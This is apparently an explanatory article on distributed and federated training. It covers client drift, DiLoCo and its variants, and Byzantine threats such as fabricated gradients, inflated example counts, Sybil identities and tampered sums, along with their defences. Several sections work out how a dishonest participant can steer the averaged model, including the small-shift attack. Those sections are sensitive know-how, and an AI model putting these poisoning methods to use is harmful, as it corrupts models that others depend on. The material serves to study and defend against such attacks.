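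Control variates correct the direction of the local steps instead of their length. At the start of a round, each client subtracts its own gradient from the average gradient of all clients, and adds the result to every gradient it computes during the round. At x = 0.8, the first client's gradient is 0.8 and the average is 0, so its correction is −0.8 and it doesn't move. The second client's correction is +0.8, so it doesn't move either. The joint optimum is now a fixed point for any number of local steps. However, the clients need the average gradient at the current model, which takes additional communication, or they must use corrections stored from earlier rounds. A hospital can store its corrections between rounds, but a phone that takes part in a training task only once has no earlier correction to use.

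A third approach, the FedOpt family of methods, changes how the server uses the average. The server passes the average change to an optimizer with momentum, or to Adam, as though it were an ordinary gradient, whereas plain FedAvg moves the model by that change directly. FedOpt can speed up training, but it does not remove drift by itself. With ten local steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the two clients' changes cancel at 0.60, so the server's optimizer receives a zero and stops there as well. FedOpt helps with drift indirectly, because a larger step at the server can make up for a smaller learning rate at the clients.

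### How much local work, and how many clients

McMahan and colleagues measured how much local steps reduce communication. They divided the MNIST collection of handwritten digits among 100 clients, first at random and then sorted by digit, so that most clients had examples of only two digits. They also trained a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with 1,146 clients. In one version each client held the lines of one speaking role, and in the other the text was shuffled. The table gives the number of rounds needed to reach 99% accuracy on the digits and 54% on Shakespeare, with a tenth of the clients taking part in each round.

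| Local training per round | Digits, shuffled | Digits, sorted | Shakespeare, shuffled | Shakespeare, by role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step on all local data | 626 | 483 | 2,488 | 3,906 |
| Five steps on all local data | 179 | 1,000 | 613 | 597 |
| Five passes in minibatches of 10 | 20 | 229 | 192 | 41 |

On shuffled digits, five passes in small minibatches cut the number of rounds by a factor of 31. On sorted digits the factor was only two, and since each round took five passes instead of one, the clients did more than twice as much computation in total. Five full-batch steps on sorted digits doubled the number of rounds. On the Shakespeare data, however, the natural division by role needed far fewer rounds than the shuffled one. McMahan and colleagues suspect this is because a few roles have a lot of text, which makes local training on them worthwhile. Heterogeneity can therefore be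 harmless or slow training down, depending on its form, so an operator has to test the number of local steps on data divided as it will be in the real run.

Too many local passes can make training stall or diverge, as happened in the Shakespeare task. McMahan and colleagues suggest reducing local work late in training, much as operators reduce the learning rate.

Adding clients to a round reduces noise, but the returns soon diminish. On sorted digits with five local passes, training took 956 rounds with one client per round, 206 with ten, and 97 with all 100. Going from ten clients to 100 thus halved the rounds but multiplied the total work by almost five. The noise comes from sampling whole clients. In the two-client example, if the server picked one client at a time and let it train fully, the model would jump between 0 and 1 forever, however much data each client had.

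### Whose data count, and who is missing

Weighting each client's update by n_k/n, its share of the examples, minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas equal weights minimise the average of the clients' losses. If one hospital holds 900 records and another holds 100, weighting by n_k/n gives the large hospital's update nine times the weight of the small one's. That suits a model meant for the typical patient, but the model may perform poorly at the small hospital.

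Equal weights give a noisier average, because the small hospital's gradient is computed from few records. If the noise per record is the same at both hospitals, the average has 2.8 times the variance it has with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. However, weighting by examples relies on counts that the clients report themselves, so a client can gain influence by overstating its count.

Clients that drop out raise a similar problem. If they drop out at random, the server can divide by the total weight of the updates that arrived and get a noisier estimate of the same average. But dropping out often depends on the data. McMahan and colleagues mention that phones of American and British English speakers will probably be plugged in at different times.

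In the two-client example, suppose each client takes one step per round, but the second client responds in only half of the rounds. If the server averages whatever arrives, the model fluctuates around 0.57 instead of settling at 0.8. The server can correct this by keeping the first client's weight at one half and doubling the second client's weight whenever it responds. To do this, the server must know how often each client responds. It can estimate that for a dozen hospitals, but hardly for phones without lasting identifiers. Waiting for every client would also remove the bias, but each round would then take as long as the slowest client needs.

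### A measured loss without an attacker

Villegas-Ch (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, compared central and federated training of a detector for abnormal behaviour in networked devices. One model was trained on the pooled data and the other with FedAvg. The data came from two collections from industrial and general networked devices and one from medical devices. Together they yielded 71,980 traces of device behaviour, of which 22,698 were used for evaluation.

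The central model had a recall of 99.3%, meaning the share of abnormal traces it flagged. The federated model's recall was 53.0% overall and only 29% on the medical devices, even with no attacker involved.

A second measurement makes the failure look easier to fix. Given one abnormal and one normal trace picked at random, the federated model scores the abnormal one higher 99.5% of the time. Some alarm threshold must therefore catch at least 90% of the anomalies while raising false alarms on no more than 5% of normal traces. The model had mostly learned to tell the two apart, but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold. The study also found that the scores had become less reliable as probabilities. Resetting the threshold requires labelled examples that represent all the clients, and a federated server may not have any.

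Any other differences between the two ways of training could also contribute to the gap in recall. The digit experiments isolate the effect of heterogeneity better, because McMahan and colleagues kept the images, network and number of clients the same and changed only which clients held which images.

### DiLoCo: the same scheme for language models

A single company can have a communication problem too, if its GPUs are in several places with slow links between them. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging to this case. Each worker is now a whole cluster with its own copy of the model, and a round has two levels:

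1. All workers start from the same parameters, x_start.
2. Each worker takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Douillard and colleagues chose H = 500.
3. Each worker computes its pseudo-gradient, x_start − x_end.
4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients.
5. An outer optimizer applies the average to x_start, and every worker continues from the result.

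The outer optimizer is SGD with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running sum of past pseudo-gradients and multiplies the weight of older ones by 0.9 each round. Douillard and colleagues set the outer learning rate to 0.7, so if every round produced the same pseudo-gradient, the outer step would grow to seven times that pseudo-gradient's length. Plain averaging, which would move the model by one length, did much worse in their tests, as did using Adam as the outer optimizer. Because of momentum, a single wrong pseudo-gradient also keeps affecting the model in later rounds, and its effects add up to seven times its share of the average.

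DiLoCo also differs from most federated methods in keeping the workers' optimizer state between rounds. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), standard FedOpt resets the clients' optimizer after each round, while DiLoCo workers keep AdamW's running averages. They can do so because the same clusters take part in every round.

The main experiment used a model with 150 million parameters and eight workers. It measured quality by perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per token, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02 while communicating 500 times less often than workers that averaged gradients at every step, which reached 15.30 after processing the same amount of data. A single worker that made eight times as many updates did better than both, at 14.72, but took eight times as long.

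Differences between the workers' data did little harm here. Douillard and colleagues sorted the training text into clusters of similar documents and gave each worker one cluster. Training was slower at first, but the final perplexity was 15.02, against 15.08 with shuffled text. This was a much milder test than giving each client only two digits, since all the clusters came from the same collection of web pages and probably shared most of their grammar and vocabulary. The result is therefore weak evidence about hospitals with different equipment and patients.

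Lost messages did little harm either. When each worker's pseudo-gradient had a 50% chance of getting lost in every round, perplexity rose by 2.1%. But the messages were lost at random, so the losses did not favour any kind of data.

### What the local steps cost in larger models

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested DiLoCo on models of up to ten billion parameters, with 30 local steps per round. A single-worker version, which saves no communication but still applies the outer momentum, beat ordinary training at every size. DiLoCo's good results against ordinary training therefore come partly from the outer optimizer, and the fairest way to measure how much splitting the work hurts performance is to compare several DiLoCo workers with one.

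| Parameters | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

Training with eight workers instead of one raised the loss on held-out text by 4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% at 2.4 billion parameters. At ten billion, two workers caused no measurable increase and four raised the loss by 0.5%. The trend is encouraging for large models, though these models are still far smaller than the largest in use.

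Charles and colleagues also varied the number of local steps from 1 to 300. Applying the outer optimizer after every step gave the worst results. With two or more local steps, the loss rose as the number of steps increased, but less so in larger models. The best outer learning rate depended on the number of workers and local steps but hardly on model size, so an operator can find it with less compute on a small model and use it for a larger one.

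In a simulation of a model with 405 billion parameters, ordinary training needed a link of 126.5 gigabits per second to keep the processors busy half of the time. Taking 100 local steps between averages reduced this to 2 gigabits per second, and taking 300 reduced it to 0.7.

Charles and colleagues note that a pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function. The proofs that justify stepping against a gradient therefore do not directly apply, and the evidence for DiLoCo comes mostly from experiments like these.

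### Updates without a common stop

In the original DiLoCo, all workers exchange their full pseudo-gradients at once. DiLoCo lowers total traffic, but each exchange still causes a burst as large as before. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) splits the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. The workers still have to synchronize, so one slow cluster delays all the others.

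The Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed that requirement. In this system from Google, each worker trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central server. For each update, the server needs fragments from a minimum number of workers, which can be as low as one. It then waits a little longer for the others, if it can do so without delaying any worker, and leaves out those that still have not sent theirs.

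Fast workers process more data between updates, so the server weights each worker's pseudo-gradient by the worker's number of tokens times its tokens per step. If all workers use the same batch size, this amounts to weighting by tokens. A worker that processes the same number of tokens as another in half as many steps gets double the weight. The server also averages the lengths and directions of the pseudo-gradients separately, which made training less sensitive to the outer optimizer's settings.

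The short wait mattered a great deal. The team trained a model with two billion parameters on eight workers that used two generations of Google's processors, and the slowest was at least 18% slower than the fastest.

| Rule for each update | Useful time | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight workers | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Go ahead with one worker | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
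| Go ahead with one, after a short wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the wait, usually only one worker was ready, so most updates involved no averaging. With the wait, the model was about as good as under full synchronisation, and the processors were never idle.

The team then simulated a cluster of 1.2 million processors, each failing once a year on average, which meant a failure about every half-minute. Ordinary training that could continue with fewer machines spent 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight workers. A five-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored almost the same with either method (69.7 and 69.8 on text, 59.4 and 58.6 on images). The real experiments used thousands of processors and models of up to nine billion parameters, so the figures for a million processors are forecasts based on simulated failures.

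Like any parameter server, this server can compare the workers' updates to look for wrong ones. But with eight workers it has only eight updates to compare, and repeating a suspect worker's computation means redoing all its steps since the last update.

### One operator, distant sites

Operators now have a practical reason to train across several sites. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Shilov (2026) reports that clusters with 100,000 or more accelerators are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect sites in different regions.

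Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes runs that use such a network to average gradients at every step instead of taking local steps. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar arrangement on a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Each site receives a share of the batch proportional to its computing capacity, so the average must weight its mean gradient by that share. The weighted average is then exactly the gradient that centralized training would compute, with no drift.

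Bandwidth is a bigger obstacle than distance. A signal in optical fibre covers 1,000 kilometres in about five milliseconds, which hardly matters if a step takes several seconds. But at two bytes per number, a gradient for 340 billion parameters takes up 680 gigabytes, and each of two sites has to send that much at every step. If a step took 20 seconds, the link would have to carry 272 gigabits per second in each direction. Averaging every 100 steps would reduce this to less than 3 gigabits per second if the traffic was spread evenly over the interval. Operators whose links are too slow to average exactly at every step have to accept some drift.

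Operators of both kinds of run can still shuffle the data across sites, which removes most of the heterogeneity that is unavoidable when training across hospitals or phones. The remaining drift arises because workers train on different random samples for many steps in a row. Recent work tries to reduce the harm from this drift. *AutoLoCo* (2026) changes the number of local steps and the outer optimizer's settings from round to round instead of fixing them in advance. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* investigates how to combine the pseudo-gradients better than with a plain average.

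## Where a wrong gradient can enter

Client drift biases a model even when every participant follows the procedure. People and machines that don't follow it introduce further errors. Someone may plant false examples, a worker may send a made-up vector, a machine may alter a sum in transit, and a server may ignore everything it receives. How much harm each can do depends first on who computes the gradients.

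### Who chooses the vector

In centrally run training, the operator's machines compute every gradient, so an outsider who supplies data can influence a gradient only through the examples they supply. In federated learning, each participant computes its own gradient, so a dishonest one can send any numbers, whatever data it holds.

In the one-parameter model from the first section, an example with input 1 and label b has gradient x − b. If the operator rejects labels outside the range 0 to 10, someone who controls the label can produce any gradient between −9 and +1 when x = 1. A label of 10 pulls x upwards, but the pull weakens as x rises and stops at x = 10. A participant who sends the gradient directly can send −1,000,000, and can repeat it however far x has moved.

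A participant also knows more than a data provider. A data provider usually has to plant examples before the run starts, and the operator's shuffle determines when the model trains on them. Participants in federated learning receive the current model in every round, as *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out, so they can adapt what they send. They can also do whatever a data provider can, by training correctly on altered data, but a data provider can match a participant's false vector only if some set of acceptable examples produces it.

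The table follows a gradient through training and lists who could change something at each stage.

| Stage | Centrally run training | Federated learning | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and labels | Authors, labellers and users can plant or alter examples | A participant can alter its own data | Central: the examples stay on file. Federated: only the effect on one participant's vector |
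| Local computation | Faulty chips, software errors, staff or intruders can change a gradient | A participant can send any vector | Central: a second machine gets a different result. Federated: an unusual vector, at most |
| Claimed weight | The operator's software counts the tokens, so only an error or an intruder can falsify the count | A participant states its own number of examples | Central: the count disagrees with the batch. Federated: an implausible number |
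| Number of identities | The operator assigns the machines, but one outsider can supply data from many accounts | One party can enrol many times if nobody checks identities | Accounts or vectors that resemble one another |
| Message in transit | Anyone with access to the cluster's network | Anyone on the route to the server | A failed signature; a blocked message looks like an ordinary dropout |
| Partial sum | Any machine that passes sums on | The server, or any machine that adds up updates for it | A repeated sum differs, but all copies of the model agree |
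| Server | Often none; with a sharded optimizer, each machine updates its own part of the model | Whoever controls the server can write any model | Little that a participant can check |
| Broadcast model | Any machine that passes parameters on | The server can send participants different models | Checksums of the received models differ |
| Saved optimizer state | Anyone who can write to the storage | Staff at the server; participants, for records they keep themselves | The file no longer matches a checksum from the time of saving |

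### Data and local computation

The outside data providers for a large language model include almost anyone who writes on the internet. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi et al.) reports that the training data for Google's Pathways Language Model was 50% social media conversations, 27% web pages, 13% books and 4% Wikipedia. It adds that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone. Workers compute correct gradients on planted examples, so checking their arithmetic cannot reveal those examples. The operator can search the data for them later and, with good records, trace them to a source.

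When a hospital alters its own records, the server never sees the altered examples, and recomputing the gradient from them would give the same vector the hospital sent. The other participants also can't tell if the hospital makes up the vector instead. Blanchard and colleagues considered having all workers agree on a sample of data and repeat the computation, but this would cancel the gain from dividing the work.

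Repeating the computation on a second machine catches a faulty chip, but not an error in software that both machines run, such as the 2024 mistake in token averaging.

A participant's good record is weak evidence of honesty. Li and colleagues describe an attack in which a participant behaves well until the server's defences rate it as reliable, sends bad updates for a while, and then behaves well again to restore its rating.

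### False example counts

In federated averaging, clients report the example counts that set their weights. According to Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, the server cannot effectively check these counts because the data are private.

Suppose nine clients have 100 examples each and a tenth claims 10,000. The total is then 10,900, and the tenth client's weight is 10,000/10,900 = 0.917. The other nine share the remaining 0.083. If the tenth client really has 100 examples, its proper weight is 0.1.

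Suppose the nine honest clients send a gradient of −4 and the tenth sends +4. With correct weights, the average is −3.2 and the model still moves in the right direction, but with the false count, the average is +3.3 and the model moves the wrong way. The false vector has the same length as the honest ones, so a limit on length would not have stopped it. To shift the average by a given amount, a client with a weight of 0.1 needs an error ten times as large in its own vector, while a client with a weight of 0.917 needs one only 1.09 times as large.

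A much smaller lie can also do great harm. If the tenth client in this group claims to have 900 examples, it gets half of the total weight, and 900 is a plausible number for a hospital.

A hospital could send its true gradient but overstate its example count because it wants a model that suits its own patients. Participants may also exaggerate for money. Li and colleagues describe federated projects that choose participants partly by the data and computing power they promise and pay them afterwards for their contribution, which rewards exaggeration even by people who don't want to harm the model.

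Research on defences has often overlooked this problem. Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2021) write in *Towards Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* that earlier work either ignored unequal amounts of data or assumed that the server already knew the right weights. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) allows for unequal amounts, but its guarantee requires Byzantine clients both to be a small share of the participants and to hold a small share of the examples. Its rule tolerates larger deviations from clients with little data, because their honest gradients are noisier. If clients report their own example counts, a client could therefore understate its count so that the rule tolerates a larger deviation, though this would also reduce any weight that depends on the count.

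Other numbers that clients report can also be false. In the threat model of *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), a Byzantine client can report a false loss along with its false gradient.

The server can cap the weight of any one client, or ignore the reported counts and weight every client equally. With equal weights, a client gains nothing by lying about its count, but anyone who can enrol more than once has extra influence over the average.

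### One party with many identities

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants. Suppose three hospitals send gradients of −5, −4 and −3, and one dishonest party sends +4 from each of four accounts. The median of the seven values is +4. The median normally resists extreme values because honest values outnumber them, but here four of the seven values are dishonest.

No rule that uses only the vectors can avoid this. If ten participants send one vector and ten send another that is far away from it, the rule must return the same result whichever ten are honest, so it fails in at least one of the two cases. To do better, the server needs other information, such as trusted data of its own or knowledge of who the participants are.

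In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested this on records of 546,028 hospital admissions, divided among ten simulated hospitals. The model predicted which patients would die in hospital. From the tenth round, fake hospitals joined the training, using real records with inverted labels. The table gives the chance that, after 50 rounds, the model scored a patient who died higher than one who survived. Guessing would give 0.50.

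| Rule for combining updates | 5 false hospitals, 10 real | 10 false hospitals, 10 real |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Median of each parameter | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Krum, which picks the vector closest to its neighbours | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold, which gives less weight to similar participants | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Identity check, then weighted average | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The median and Krum worked well against five false hospitals but failed against ten. With ten, the model learned the inverted labels and so did worse than guessing.

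FoolsGold succeeded because false hospitals with a common aim sent similar updates. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced the method after finding that existing defences, including a variant of Krum, were inadequate against Sybils. But FoolsGold works only if the attacker's accounts resemble each other more than the honest ones do. In another test, five false hospitals sent random vectors that differed from one another. The real hospitals' updates were now the more similar ones, so by round 26 FoolsGold had given the false hospitals all the weight, and the score fell to 0.46.

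The identity check screens updates by sender, regardless of their content. An authority issues a credential to each licensed hospital, and the system rejects updates from anyone else. During training, it rejected all 15,785 attempts by fake hospitals. This approach suits hospitals because public authorities already license them, but phones have no equivalent licensing.

A credential also doesn't show whether an update is good. When the largest real hospital inverted its own labels, the score under weighted averaging fell to an average of 0.75, and to 0.41 when the two largest did so. Scores varied widely between the three runs in each case. Taking the median after the identity check kept the score at 0.89, because the dishonest hospitals were now certain to be a minority.

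An outsider can't add workers to centrally run training by opening accounts. Opening many accounts does let one person supply more of the training data, and so plant more examples, but it doesn't change who computes the gradients.

### Messages and partial sums

A correct vector can change on its way to the server. An ordinary checksum catches accidental damage, but someone who can replace the message can usually replace the checksum too. A digital signature lets the server confirm who sent the vector and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but the sender may still have made the vector up.

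Signatures do not stop an attacker from blocking messages. In the two-client example of the last section, losing half of the second client's updates moved the model from 0.8 to 0.57, even though the updates that arrived were unaltered. An attacker who blocks those updates on purpose gets the same effect, and in the server's logs the client only appears unreliable.

Operators of training clusters often rely on keeping outsiders off the network. PyTorch's *Security Policy* warns that, for speed, the library's distributed features send messages unencrypted and have no authorization protocol. Anyone who can reach the network can run code with the privileges of the training job. An intruder on the network can therefore do far more than alter one gradient, and the assumption that outsiders can touch only the data no longer holds.

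All-reduce adds another risk, because machines pass on sums that contain other machines' gradients. In the ring of four machines described earlier, machine 3 receives a1 + a2, adds a3 and sends the result to machine 4. If it sends something else, the contributions of machines 1 and 2 are lost or changed before they reach machine 4. Machine 4 then adds a4 and distributes a wrong total. All copies of the model apply this same total, so their checksums still match.

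Machine 3 could cause the same error by falsifying its own gradient, but the operator could detect that by recomputing the gradient. Recomputing it doesn't reveal a change made during the summing, because the gradient was correct when machine 3 computed it. A limit on the length of each worker's gradient doesn't help either, since it applies before the summing starts.

Tampering is easier to notice later in the ring. If machine 1 alters the finished sum A before passing it on, machines 2 and 3 apply a different update from machine 4. Their copies of the model then differ, and comparing checksums reveals the difference.

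*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) presents an all-reduce for volunteers who don't trust each other. Each machine combines everyone's versions of one chunk of the gradient, so a wrong result for that chunk can be traced to one machine. All machines publish short digests of their chunks before the exchange, so that any later change to a chunk can be detected.

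The machines also need to check each result without collecting all the vectors again. For a plain average, they can check that the differences between the inputs and the reported average add up to zero. If three machines hold −2, −4 and 3, the average is −1 and the differences are −1, −3 and 4. If the combining machine reports 0 instead, the differences are −2, −4 and 3, which add up to −3. For long vectors, each machine publishes a single number, the component of its difference along a random direction. The machines draw that direction only after the combining machine has committed to its result, so the combining machine can't choose an error that the test would miss. Gorbunov and colleagues use a version of this test adapted to their own rule, which limits the influence of distant vectors.

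A dishonest machine can abuse checks of this kind by accusing an honest one to get it expelled. In this system, the other machines recompute the accused machine's gradient and expel the accuser if the gradient was right. They can do this because every machine has access to all the training data, so hospitals with private records could not use this method.

### The server, the model it sends and the state it saves

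Most defences against dishonest workers assume an honest server. Tertulino and colleagues, for example, state that their identity check works only if the server combines exactly the updates that passed it. A dishonest server can discard every correct gradient it receives and set the model's parameters to whatever it chooses. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019) conclude in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* that this would make the learning process "almost useless".

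A participant can't check the average, because it has only its own update and the models it received before and after, not everyone else's updates. It can test the new model on its own data, which may reveal a ruined model but probably not a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

In a cluster without a server, a sharded optimizer makes each machine act as the server for its share of the parameters. If one machine makes an error, all the others receive the same wrong values. In runs like Trinity Large, 16 groups each hold the full set of parameters, so 16 machines compute every part. Comparing their results, which should be identical, can reveal an error.

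An error in the broadcast model makes honest workers produce wrong gradients. In the first section's example, workers A and B computed −3 and −5 at x = 1. If B receives x = 3 by mistake, it correctly computes a gradient of +15. The average is then +6 instead of −4, and the update moves x from 1 to 0.4 instead of 1.4. To catch this, workers can return their gradient with a checksum of the model they used.

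Saved optimizer state is easy to overlook because it contains no gradients from the current step. If someone multiplies Adam's running average v by 10,000 for some parameters, √v grows a hundredfold, and those parameters move at about 1% of their normal rate when training resumes. With β₂ = 0.999, the excess in v takes about 9,000 updates to shrink to the size of the correct value. Every gradient during those updates may be correct, and all copies of the model agree because they loaded the same file. In federated learning, someone could similarly change the server's momentum or the corrections that clients store between rounds.

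A checksum made when a checkpoint is saved, and stored somewhere else, reveals later changes to the file. A changed file could also run code of its own if it is loaded with PyTorch's safe-loading option switched off. PyTorch's policy treats models as programs and forbids loading untrusted checkpoints this way.

### Designs without a trusted server

One way to avoid depending on a single server is to run several. The classical method keeps all of them in exactly the same state by having them agree on every update, but this means exchanging very large vectors repeatedly at each step. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis let the servers drift slightly apart instead. Their system, LiuBei, works as follows:

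1. Every server collects gradients from all workers and combines them with a rule that resists a minority of false ones.
2. Each worker uses its own gradient to predict the next model, then fetches the actual model from one server.
3. The worker checks that the fetched model is close enough to its prediction, and that the gradient has changed by a plausible amount for the distance the model moved.
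4. If the model fails either test, the worker tries another server.
5. At regular intervals, the servers exchange their models and combine them to remove the drift.

LiuBei needs at least 3f + 1 servers to withstand f dishonest ones, so four servers can tolerate one dishonest server. Honest workers must also outnumber dishonest ones. Compared with ordinary training in TensorFlow, LiuBei lost about 5% in accuracy and took about 24% longer to converge.

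LiuBei also needs a known limit on network delays, so that it can treat a machine that misses the deadline as having failed. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) removes that requirement with ByzSGD, a system that works even when nearly a third of the servers and a third of the workers are faulty or malicious. Convergence took about 32% longer than in ordinary training, and throughput overhead ranged from 24% to 220%.

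Both designs assume that nobody can create false identities and that all workers draw their data from the same distribution. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* suggests a hospital or bank with several branches as a user, but branches with different patients or customers would break the second assumption.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, drop that assumption and the server too. Each machine holds its own data and its own copy of the model. The difficulty is that a dishonest machine can send different vectors to different recipients. They prove that learning in this setting is equivalent to a simpler problem, averaging agreement. In that problem, each honest machine starts with a vector, exchanges messages with the others and ends with a new vector. If Δ is the largest distance between two honest starting vectors, a solution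 without random choices must meet two conditions:

- the new vectors lie within Δ/2ᴺ of each other, where N sets how hard the machines try to agree
- the average of the new vectors lies within C·Δ of the average of the honest starting vectors, where C is a constant.

Machines can use a method for averaging agreement to learn together. At each step, they run it on their gradients, update their models, and run it again on the models to stop them drifting apart. Conversely, machines that can learn together can also find the average of their starting vectors. If each machine's loss is the squared distance between the model and its own starting vector, the mean of these losses is lowest at that average.

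Because of this equivalence, limits on agreement are also limits on learning. If messages can take any length of time, agreement is impossible when a third or more of the machines are dishonest. A machine can't wait for all n messages, because the f dishonest machines may never send theirs, so it must proceed after n − f. The f missing messages may all be from slow but honest machines, in which case f of the messages that did arrive are false. Honest messages are a majority of the n − f only if n is greater than 3f. If delays have a known limit, agreement needs only an honest majority of machines.

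Even then, the machines can't recover the honest average exactly. With nine honest machines and one dishonest one, and no limit on delays, no method can guarantee a C below 2/9. The more the honest machines' data differ, the larger Δ becomes and the more a dishonest machine can bias the result. If the honest machines' data come from the same distribution, this lasting bias disappears, and the machines can make the remaining gradient arbitrarily small.

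El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues measured how much two methods slowed training on ten machines when set to tolerate one dishonest machine. The faster method slowed training by a factor of up to 1.7 when the data were alike and by almost three times as much when they differed. It needs more than six times as many machines as there are dishonest ones. The other method needs only just over three times as many, but slowed training more than tenfold.

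## How far wrong gradients move the average and the model

One wrong gradient can move a plain average any distance unless the operator limits gradient length. The harm to the model also depends on how often errors occur, so a small error repeated at every step can do more harm than a huge one that occurs once.

### One worker against any weighted sum

Blanchard and colleagues need one line to prove that a single Byzantine worker can set the average to any vector. Their proof covers every rule that multiplies each worker's vector by a fixed weight other than zero and adds up the results:

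F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

In a plain average, every weight λ is 1/n. In federated averaging, the weights are the clients' shares of the examples. Suppose worker n knows the other vectors and wants the result to be U. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ

The server multiplies this vector by λₙ, which cancels the division. The honest terms then cancel too, and F = U. This works for any nonzero λₙ, so if the server gives a suspect worker less weight, the worker only has to send a longer vector. A weight of zero would solve the problem, but the server must first find out which worker is Byzantine.

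Suppose ten workers train a model with one parameter. Nine honest workers send gradients of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 9 and have a mean of 1.0. The tenth worker can make the average of all ten −1 by sending −19, which brings the sum to −10. The model then moves as far as it would with only the honest gradients, but in the opposite direction.

The tenth worker doesn't need to know the other workers' gradients exactly. If it guesses that they sum to 8 instead of 9, it sends −18 and the average is −0.9. When all workers draw their examples from the same pool, a worker can estimate this sum well from its own gradient.

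Clipping the average afterwards leaves its direction reversed, as in the earlier clipping example. A threshold of 0.5 turns an average of −1 into −0.5, so if the tenth worker repeats the attack at every step, the loss keeps rising, but more slowly.

### Limiting each vector before averaging

A limit works much better when the server applies it to each vector before adding them up. Suppose the server shortens every vector longer than C to length C, and b of the n workers are Byzantine. Compare the result with the average the server would have computed if those b workers had been honest. A false vector and the honest one it replaces both have length at most C, so they differ by at most 2C. The b differences add up to at most 2bC, and the average shifts by at most

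2bC/n

With C = 1.2 in the example, the −19 shrinks to −1.2 and the average is 0.78. If the tenth worker had been honest and sent 1.0, the average would have been 1.0, so the shift is 0.22, just below the bound of 0.24. At this limit, Byzantine workers would have to make up more than 45% of the workers to reverse the average's direction.

Real gradients are less favourable, because most of their length may be sampling noise. Suppose the honest vectors have length 10, but their mean has length 1 because the noise cancels. The limit must be about 10 to leave the honest vectors intact. If a fraction f of the workers sends vectors of length 10 pointing directly opposite the honest mean, the average has a component of (1 − f) − 10f along that mean. This turns negative once f exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Lowering the limit to 5 doesn't help, because it halves the honest vectors and their mean along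 with the false ones. Giving each worker a larger minibatch helps by reducing the noise.

### Why a small shift matters

Now suppose the tenth worker sends 0.8, the same value as one of the honest workers. The average is 0.98, a shift of 0.02, and the step is 2% too short. This is harmless while the honest gradient is large, but the honest mean approaches zero near the best value of the parameter. If the tenth worker keeps sending 0.2 less than the honest mean, the shift of 0.02 remains.

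Let the loss along one direction be ½hx², where h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes with x. This loss is lowest at x = 0. The correct gradient is hx, but the shift makes the server's average hx − 0.02. Training then settles at x = 0.02/h, where this average is zero. The table shows the effect for three curvatures, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature h | Error in the resting point | Rise in loss there | Updates to cover half the distance |
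|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | 693 |

The same shift does the most harm in the flattest direction, because the honest gradient there is too weak to counteract it. Sending the −19 once puts the model only 0.2 units from where an honest step would have taken it. The constant shift needs 693 updates to move the model 1 unit, but a large run makes about a million.

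Unlike random errors, a constant shift does not cancel over many updates, and it is hard to see in any one step. The honest values in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the average of ten has a typical error of about 0.04, twice the shift. A server that kept records could detect that one worker is always 0.2 below the others. But in federated learning, a client with unusual data may differ from the rest just as consistently, and a phone may take part only once.

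### Shifts hidden among honest differences

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) turned this effect into an attack that does damage with small changes, whereas earlier attacks and defences assumed that large ones were necessary. The corrupt workers send the honest mean with a small shift in every parameter, at most 1.5 standard deviations of the honest values. They estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own correct results, so they don't need to see other workers' gradients. These estimates work when all workers draw from the same data, as they do in a well-shuffled central run.

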